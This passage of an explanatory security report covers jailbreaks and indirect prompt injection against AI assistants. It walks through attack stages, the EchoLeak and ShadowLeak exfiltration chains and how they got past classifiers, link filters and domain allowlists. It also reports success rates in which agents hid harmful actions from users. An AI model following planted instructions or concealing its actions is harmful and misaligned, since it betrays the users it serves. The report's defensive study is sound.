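| Probe, then combined score | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The cost savings are clear, but the final improvement in robustness is less certain. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12 percent chance of one or none. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison is still rough because the systems guarded different models and Anthropic changed the bounty terms over time.

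Participants in the programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions. They had also found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result for the final system is therefore best read as evidence of what bounty hunters can do.

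These classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitution. They would not block a prompt that gets the mail assistant to write a fraudulent invoice, because it has nothing to do with weapons.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so it measures how long its experts need to find one. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak worked. Jailbreaking the later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

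The effort an attack takes varies just as widely within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher on the same testing programme, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have concentrated on the subjects that worry them most. AISI adds that these subjects may be easier to guard, because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about them. A company worried about fraud or harassment shouldn't assume that the 5-hour figure applies to it.

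Seven hours is not much for a determined criminal, but a delay can be worth having even if the safeguard eventually fails. Building a model with a given ability has quickly become cheaper, so safeguards on today's best models can't keep their abilities scarce forever. AISI argues that safeguards can keep those abilities from most people while governments and companies prepare.

Time to break a system also doesn't measure how much damage the jailbreak allows, which can be hard to agree on. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that, according to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic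 considered the bypass narrow. The same month, SecurityWeek reported that a researcher had publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only publicly available information. It also said that its classifiers are separate from the model, so a prompt that overcomes the model's refusals does not switch them off.

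Anthropic was judging its own product in both cases. An agreed scale would give outsiders a standard for checking such judgements. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July 2026, along with a list of the uses that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

### Limits on the account

Users can retry cheaply, but they usually have to hold an account, and the provider can watch it, slow it down or close it. Vassilev and colleagues suggest several measures of this kind:

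- Rate limits cap the number of queries that an account can send, which makes searching slower.
- Restricted output withholds details such as token probabilities, which tell a search program whether it is getting closer.
- Logging and account action let the provider find people who keep triggering the classifiers, and ban them.
- Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back under another name.

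The results for Anthropic's final system show how much these measures can add to a classifier. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.000005 per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 137,000 of them for an even chance of success. If the provider closed each account after 50 attempts, the attacker would need around 2,700 accounts, each with about a 0.025 percent chance of success. The true protection is weaker, because real attackers learn from their failures and some search for working prompts on another model first. But a classifier that would eventually fail against unlimited attempts can still be quite strong when each account is limited to 50.

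AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated search that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers after about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's after about 800,000. The search used accounts exempt from bans. AISI concluded that providers should look for suspicious patterns across many interactions as well as judging each one separately.

All of this depends on knowing who holds the accounts. When the Commerce Department's order arrived, Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It disabled both models for every customer, and Fable 5 returned only on July 1, after the department lifted the controls. Checking nationality is harder than recognising a banned user, but a public service that opens an account for anyone with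 an email address will struggle with both. An employer, such as the company that runs the mail assistant, knows exactly who its users are and can discipline one who attacks the assistant. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because anyone can run a copy without an account.

### Checking the user's own rights

Vassilev and colleagues consider current models so vulnerable to their users that they also recommend designing systems on the assumption that the model will misbehave. It may leak any sensitive data it can access and take any harmful action available to it. This suggests that ordinary software, rather than the model, should control access to data and tools by checking each request against the signed-in user's rights. Hardy's remedy for the compiler at Tymshare is similar, in that each action uses the authority of the person who requested it.

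Suppose an employee falsely tells the mail assistant that she is an administrator investigating a complaint and asks for a colleague's recent messages, and the model fully accepts the claim.

1. When the employee signed in, the company's identity service gave the application a credential, a piece of data that proves to the mail server whom the application is acting for.
2. The model produces a tool call that asks for the colleague's mailbox.
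3. The application passes the call to the mail server and attaches the employee's credential. The credential never enters the context, so the model can neither read it nor replace it.
4. The mail server looks up whether this employee may open that mailbox. She may not, so it returns an error.

In the formula, the employee's text u can change the model's output y, and y can name any mailbox in the company. The credential belongs to the code c, which u can't alter. A more convincing story in her prompt won't change the server's response, because the server never reads the story.

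The company could instead have given the assistant one service account that can open every mailbox, and a line in the system prompt telling the model to show employees only their own mail. This design would look the same in a demonstration, but the server would accept a request for the colleague's mail because the account is authorized to make it. The colleague's privacy would then depend on whether the model followed the system prompt despite the story.

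Checking a user's permissions protects data only where the application runs the check, and copies of a message can exist elsewhere. If the assistant searches an index of everyone's documents, the application has to remove passages the employee isn't allowed to read before it adds the results to the context, because the employee can extract anything in the context. Notes saved from one employee's sessions must not appear in another employee's sessions.

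Fine-tuning creates a copy of the company's correspondence that is harder to control. The company trained this model on past messages, every employee uses the same parameters, and no server checks permissions when the model reproduces a sentence from those messages. An old message from the colleague may therefore be exposed if it was in the training data, even though his mailbox is safe. The company can reduce that risk by removing sensitive messages before training or, more strictly, by training only on text that every user of the assistant is allowed to read.

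Permissions also don't prevent a jailbreak that produces only text, since there is no file or mailbox to protect. Refusals, classifiers and account limits have to deal with the fraudulent email, at least until someone tries to send it. Permissions don't stop employees from misusing rights they have, either. An employee who is allowed to write to every client can have the assistant do so, just as they could from their own mail program. The company can still cap the number of messages or require a second person's approval for large mailings.

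The server checks whether the employee is authorized to do something, but it cannot verify whether she wants it done. This check is enough against a user who attacks through her own prompts, because the assistant, using her credential, can reach only what she could already reach herself.

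## Outsiders who plant instructions in content the model reads

A stranger can get past the mail server's permission checks by putting instructions for the mail assistant in an email to an employee. If the model follows them, the application attaches the employee's credential to each request as usual, so the requests pass the checks.

An attack is an indirect prompt injection if the attacker doesn't operate the application and the hostile text arrives at run time through something the application reads. The attacker therefore can't type a prompt, pick the task or read the reply. The text changes the model's input but not its parameters.

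The user is usually the victim, because the assistant works with her mailbox and her permissions. The account limits that work against hostile users are therefore nearly useless here. Closing her account would punish the person under attack and leave the planted text in place for the next reader. She also appears responsible in the logs, because every search and message went out under her credential. The company can block the sender's address, but a new one is free, and an attacker who plants text on a web page has no account for the provider to close.

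### Five stages of an attack

An attack that steals information through the mail assistant has to get through five stages:

1. The stranger writes an ordinary enquiry about a delivery and adds a paragraph of instructions for the assistant. White text on a white background would hide the paragraph from the employee, but the model would still receive it.
2. The email has to enter a context. This may happen the same day, when the employee asks for a summary of unanswered mail. If the assistant fetches only messages relevant to a request, the stranger can improve the odds by using words that such requests are likely to contain.
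3. The model has to treat the paragraph as an instruction, although it arrived as part of a message to summarise.
4. The model produces a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for contracts, and the application runs it. David C advises designers to assume that the harm could be as great as if the attacker had direct access to the same tools.
5. The results have to leave the company. The assistant could simply email them. If it can't send mail, the model can put the stolen text into the web address of a link or an image. The attacker's server then records the text when any program requests that address.

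Planted instructions can cause harm without sending any data to the attacker. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an employee asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant follows them, and the employee misses the deadline. Planted text can also disable part of a service, for example by stating that the model may not use its search tool.

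### Where outsiders can write

The stages are much the same for other channels, but the people who can write to each one differ:

| Channel | Who can write to it | Where planted text might be |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment, job listing or advertisement there | A product review, or a part of the page that browsers don't display |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The message or an attachment |
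| Shared documents and code | Staff, and outsiders with editing rights; for public code, anyone who can propose a change | A comment, a configuration file, or the description of a proposed change |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the records that the tool returns, and the tool's supplier | The notes field of a customer record, or an entry in a log |
| Images | Whoever made or edited the image | Words in a screenshot, or small changes to the pixels |
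| Stored memory | Outsiders only indirectly, through text in the context when the application saves a note | A note that looks like the employee's own preference |

A trustworthy channel can therefore carry an untrustworthy person's words. A company may have good reason to trust an online shop, but the shop's customers write the reviews. Likewise, the tool that looks up a customer record may work perfectly and return a sentence that the customer typed into a form. (A tool's own description can contain hostile instructions too, but its supplier writes that.)

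An attacker can also split an injection into stages. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections in which a short planted instruction directs the model to another page that contains the rest of the attack. Someone who inspects the original document would find only an innocent-looking reference.

### Persistence and spread

An attack can persist in the assistant's memory after the planted text is gone. Suppose the stranger's email gets the assistant to save a note that invoices should also go to an outside address. The application inserts that note into later contexts as one of the employee's preferences. The attack no longer depends on anyone retrieving the email, and deleting the email doesn't remove the note. Unless the application records where each note came from, an administrator who reads the saved notes can't tell this one from a preference the employee stated.

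An injection can also spread itself. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, which would make the text a kind of worm. A rough formula gives the conditions for an outbreak. If each affected assistant writes to n contacts, a share a of them have an assistant that reads their mail, and each of those assistants obeys with probability p, then one infection causes on average

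R = n × a × p

new ones. The worm spreads as long as R is above 1. With 300 contacts, a third of whom have an assistant, it needs p to be only a little over 1 percent. The formula ignores overlap between people's contact lists, which would slow the spread. Even so, a success rate that seems negligible for one email could be enough for a worm.

### Planted falsehoods

A planter can mislead an application without giving the model any instructions. Suppose a contractor with editing rights adds a paragraph to a shared document saying that clients may return goods for 90 days, when the real limit is 30. When an employee asks the assistant about returns, the search finds the paragraph and the model repeats the claim. The model has treated the document as information and answered from it, as its developers intended.

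Vassilev and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, a 2024 paper that changed a system's answers to chosen questions by adding a few false passages to its knowledge base, the collection it searches. A few can be enough because the system may retrieve only the five best matches from a million passages. An attacker who can guess the question can write passages that match it closely, and three of them would outnumber the true passages among those five. Phantom, a later attack, used a single crafted document that could serve several of an attacker's goals.

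A defence that finds and removes instructions misses these passages because they contain none. Even a model that kept instructions and data perfectly separate would repeat them. It would score perfectly on the test by Zverev and colleagues, which checks whether a model follows commands in its data, not whether the data are true. To catch the false returns policy, someone has to check whether the contractor is a reliable source on returns.

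A false passage can do less than an instruction, since it can't make the assistant search a mailbox. The damage depends on who or what acts on the answer. An employee might notice that 90 days is wrong, but an agent that pays invoices could send money to a false account number without asking anyone.

### EchoLeak

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection in 2023 by using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its system rules. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the same kind of flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email and documents. A phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link. The flaw became known in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

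EchoLeak, an attack on the same product, didn't need the click. Researchers at Aim Security, a security company, built it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. As Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025), the attacker in this scenario has no account at the target company and can't query Copilot, but can email an employee whose mail and files Copilot can read. The attack had to get past several safeguards:

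1. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch planted instructions. The researchers worded theirs as a normal business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let the email through. The email also asked for no mention of itself in any reply, so Copilot's answer gave no hint of where the instructions came from.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about sensitive internal matters, and Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material. It followed the planted text and put confidential details into a web address that the attacker controlled. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
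3. A link still needs someone to click it, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as an image. Programs that display a reply normally fetch its images without asking.
4. Copilot's interface loaded images only from approved domains, which ruled out the attacker's server. One approved domain, however, hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The researchers sent the image request through that service, which passed the data on.

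The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

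Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that took data out of a working product. The 2024 flaw also fits that description, except that it required a click. EchoLeak shows how much an injection depends on ordinary software. Only the classifier was designed to detect planted instructions. The link filter, the automatic image loading and the list of approved domains are part of the code around the model, and a stricter setting in any of them could have kept the data inside the company.

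A similar attack called ShadowLeak sent data out by a different route. It targeted ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox, put it in a web address, and visit that address. The request came from the service's machines instead of the user's browser, so an employer that monitors its staff's computers might have no record of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

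### How often planted instructions work

The largest comparison of direct and indirect attacks comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with AISI among its sponsors. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools and explicit rules. They won prizes for getting agents to break the rules, either by typing to them or by planting text in data that the agents would read. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives these success rates, as percentages of user sessions:

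| What the attacker got the agent to do | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Adopt a goal that conflicts with its rules | 7.0 | Not measured |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since participants chose how to attack, and the scenarios that allowed planted text may have been easier for other reasons. Developers have trained models extensively to refuse harmful requests from users, but that training plausibly helps less against planted instructions. These often ask for something that would be routine if the user wanted it, such as changing a file's permissions, so the request itself gives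 the model less reason to refuse.

A later Gray Swan competition tested only indirect attacks, on 13 models that included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply, because many users read only that reply. Dziemian and colleagues report 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2 percent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools such as email and shopping services were the most vulnerable at 4.8 percent, followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen at 3.1 percent and coding agents at 2.5 percent.

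These rates can't be compared directly with those from 2025, which were counted per session and didn't require concealment. The concealment requirement roughly halved the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about 53 percent of those also passed the concealment test, which gives the 8.5 percent. Participants also had advantages that a real attacker would lack, because they could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack.

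Like jailbreaks, planted instructions can transfer between models, so an attacker can test them on one system before using them on another. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful of 27 general strategies, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style can outweigh the markers around it. However, it succeeded only slightly more often than attempts overall, at 4.3 percent compared with 3.2 percent.

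Developers have begun to publish their own results by channel. VentureBeat summarises Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded within 30 attempts. Attacks must therefore have nearly always failed in some test cases and succeeded quickly in others, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular case.

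Newer models resist these attacks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks through the browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2 percent for Opus 5. The browser result is impressive, but Anthropic was testing its own product. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent, and an agent that reads thousands of pages a day would meet many more situations than the test covered.

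### Planted instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) studied the instructions people actually plant, whereas competitions measure what skilled people can do when paid to try. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. Removing pages that merely discussed prompt injection left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Data from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

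Site operators planted 81 percent of the instructions in the Common Crawl data. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, planted 18 percent, and users writing comments planted 2 percent. Most of the operators seem to have been fighting automated readers, but site owners who defend their own pages still count as content planters. The most common instructions were meant to fill a model's output with rubbish, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 to expose bots by making them include a telltale word. Around 1,500 promoted a product, person or source. One site claimed on 540 pages to be the authoritative source on its subject and told models to trust no other, combining an instruction with a claim that may well be false. Only 13 instructions were meant to extract secrets.

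About 70 percent of the instructions were in places that browsers never display. More than half of all the instructions were in headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page, and a model receives those only if the application puts them into the context. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different planted instructions, with each page in four formats. Models followed the instruction in 3.9 percent of runs when they received plain text, and in 1.1 percent when they received the page's HTML code. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that marks a line as hidden, so the line looks like any other sentence. When models received the complete server response, the rate was 0.2 percent, but a quarter of the runs in that format ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection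 and followed it anyway.

Google searched Common Crawl in a similar way and found mostly pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, and businesses trying to improve how assistants describe them. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. But malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Shared wording is weak evidence of organisation, though, since people also copy phrases from one another. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95 percent of all instructions, including the harmless ones.

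All these counts are probably too low. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages, and a site can show its planted text only to visitors that appear to be AI agents. Common Crawl also contains no mailboxes or private documents, where attackers could find more valuable data. These searches would have missed the EchoLeak email both because it avoided the typical phrases and because it was sent directly to an employee's inbox.

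## Defences against planted content

A company can defend its mail assistant against planted instructions by making the model less likely to follow them, or by limiting what the assistant can do if the model follows them. Training the model, marking untrusted text and using detectors are all meant to stop the model from following planted instructions. Limits on tools and data have to work even when the model follows every instruction in a stranger's email.

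### Training a model to rank its instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's context by priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts the system prompt first, the user second and text from third parties last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore it otherwise. For example, if a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, a user should be able to switch it to Spanish but not turn it into a gardening adviser.

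To train a model to ignore instructions planted in web search results, the researchers had a second model write such instructions and rewarded it for misleading the first. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. The trained model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, resisted attacks better than before in all their tests, including tests of jailbreaks, which were absent from the new training data. But it also refused some harmless requests.

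Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's current rule more exactly. It ranks four roles: system, developer, user and tool. Starting from B₀, the set of all possible responses, the model takes each role in turn:

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if that leaves at least one response; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

Here C_i is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Each role can narrow the set of responses that the roles above it left open. If a role's instructions would leave no responses, the model ignores those instructions.

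Taken literally, this rule allows any planted instruction that doesn't conflict with another instruction. If an employee asks for a summary of her mail, a stranger's request to forward a contract doesn't conflict with hers, because she hasn't forbidden it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using tools. That is safer, but it doesn't suit an employee who tells the assistant to do whatever a client's email asks.

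### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes the appearance of outside text so that the model can more easily tell it apart from its instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after a document, datamarking puts one between its words, and encoding rewrites the document in a code the model can read. In each case, the developer uses the system prompt to explain the marking and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

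Microsoft researchers tested these methods on 1,000 documents that each told the model to abandon its task and reply with a single keyword. A warning in the system prompt hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which still followed the planted instruction about 60 percent of the time. Delimiters cut that rate by about half. In a summarising task, datamarking reduced it from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent without making the model worse at ordinary language tasks. Encoding lowered the rate to zero for summaries and 1.8 percent for question answering, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes when it decoded the text. GPT-4, a stronger model, decoded it well.

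An attacker who learns which delimiters an application uses can add a false end to the document. More thorough markings may work for a reason their designers didn't intend. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which Google inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The marker worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model, so it would probably be less effective against attacks in some languages. The result suggests that the marker doesn't help the model much in understanding where the text came from, which fits evidence from Ye and colleagues that style can outweigh role markers.

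### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that checks outside text before the assistant's model reads it, much as jailbreak classifiers check a user's prompts. Developers usually train detectors on a mix of harmless text and known injections. Some detectors block a suspicious document. Others use a general-purpose language model to find and remove the suspected instructions, then pass on the rest. *ToolFence* (2026) describes one detector of this second kind, PromptArmor.

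Whether a sentence is an attack often depends on who wrote it and for whom. Hines and colleagues point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when it comes from the user but may be malicious inside a document. Business mail is full of requests meant for a human reader, and the email in EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by imitating one. A detector strict enough to catch that email would also block many genuine ones.

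David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison (2025) objects to detectors more generally in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Vendors advertise that their products catch 95 percent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying until a message falls in the remaining 5 percent.

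### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most published defences had done well against fixed sets of attacks, which cannot adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences against attackers who could adapt. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. They also held a competition among more than 500 people, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

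| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | Up to 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Screens text with a detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% each |
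| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks in the same benchmark had success rates as low as 1 percent against Prompt Sandwiching and spotlighting, and the published attack success rate for MetaSecAlign was 2 percent. MELON runs each task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as caused by planted text. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time even when the attacker didn't know about this check, and 95 percent of the time when the attacker did.

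These percentages show that a good score against fixed attacks is little evidence that a defence is secure. They can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one as its original paper did where they could. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated attacks succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario.

A stranger who emails a company would usually be in a weaker position than these attackers. In the tests of detectors, for example, the attack program received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The difference is smaller if the stranger can test attacks from an account on the same product. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because detectors are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks, such as most of those found on the public web.

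### Newer models and safeguards

The training-based defences learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue, from experience with image recognition, that training gives a model real robustness only if it keeps generating new attacks as the model improves. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way. Each exercise had a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checked whether GPT-5 Mini had followed it. An attacking model wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and revised it using the results.

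Across 16 tests, the share of conflicts that the model handled correctly rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent on average. On OpenAI's fixed collection of instructions planted in an agent's data, it rose from 44 to 100 percent. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks like those in its training, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model, 11.7 percent against the trained model, and 7.1 percent against the trained model with a second copy checking each response.

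That is a large improvement under adaptive attack, though most of these tasks were simple conflicts over a password or a banned word and had little to do with planted emails. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. Checking the responses slowed the climb. The training also made the model do slightly worse in a comparison of chat quality and on a measure of users' preferences.

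Anthropic has published results for safeguards on its models' browser use. The tests gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8 percent of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. An older set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 percent, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improved set reduced the rate from 13.8 to 1.9 percent.

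In a different test of Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded far more often than Dziemian and colleagues found. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. The two tests used different attacks, tasks and ways of counting, so a company can't use either to estimate its own risk. Newer models such as Opus 5 do better, but even a low rate is no guarantee of safety when one successful attack could expose a whole mailbox.

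### Reducing the model's privileges

As a guide to limiting what a system may do, David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. If several parties' text is in the context, a strict reading allows only the actions that all of them could take:

rights(context) = rights(party 1) ∩ rights(party 2) ∩ …

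A stranger can email the company but can't open its shared documents. Once the stranger's message enters the context, the assistant shouldn't be able to open them either, even though the employee can. This would stop the theft described earlier even if the model obeyed the message, because obeying it would give the stranger no access they didn't already have.

The rule would also stop a lot of useful work. An employee might ask the assistant to answer a client's question using the shared delivery schedule. Reading the question would reduce the assistant's rights to the client's, and since the client can't open the schedule, neither could the assistant. Practical designs relax the rule. Some forbid only the most dangerous combinations of rights, while others keep outside text away from the model that decides what to do.

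### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect the data and send it out. If any one is missing, this type of theft fails. In most of the cases he has collected, the vendor fixed the flaw by closing the route through which data left.

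That route may not look like a communication tool. In EchoLeak, the route was Copilot's interface, which loaded an image automatically. A developer who looked only for a tool named "send email" would have missed it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions as well as theft. An agent may have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. Applied to the mail assistant, the rule leaves three options:

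- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders.
- The assistant reads mail from anyone but runs in a test environment without sensitive data.
- The assistant reads anyone's mail and the employee's private data, but sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft.

The Rule of Two covers some attacks that the trifecta leaves out. For example, planted text can make an agent delete important files without sending any data, and deletion counts as a change under the rule. An agent can sometimes switch properties safely. In Meta's example, an agent starts by searching the internet, then gains access to internal systems and can no longer communicate externally.

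Both rules simplify the idea of reduced privileges by asking a few yes-or-no questions about the whole session instead of comparing the rights of everyone whose text the model has read. A developer can answer these questions in an afternoon but may miss problems. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email, so a list of trusted senders doesn't guarantee trusted text. Memory can also carry planted text into a new session that seems to contain none. Meta warns that its rule doesn't prevent false answers, and that a user may approve an action without reading it.

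### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that an agent built for every possible task can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six ways of building more limited ones:

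| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing to the model, which doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
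| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Change the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before the application reads outside text | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the reply, because this pattern is mainly for hostile prompts |

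Map-reduce limits what planted content can do by restricting the answer a model can give about each file. If an employee asks the assistant to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions planted in a file can cause that file to be included with the invoices, but they can't make the assistant search for anything else.

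An agent that can't read the results of its actions is less useful, but how much less depends on the task. An agent that answers questions from a database often examines its first results before deciding what to look up next. If it can't read them, it can't judge whether it has enough information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect smaller losses for an email and calendar assistant, because outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes or in what order.

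A fixed plan isn't always safe, however. An assistant that organises files might commit in advance to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could still cause it to find confidential files and move them to a public folder.

In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model reads outside text and another plans the actions without seeing that text. The planning model handles only the name of a value, such as "address 1", and ordinary software fills in the value when it calls the tool. But planted text can still make the reading model return the wrong address. The planning model would then send a confidential document to the attacker without having read the attacker's text.

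### A request through CaMeL

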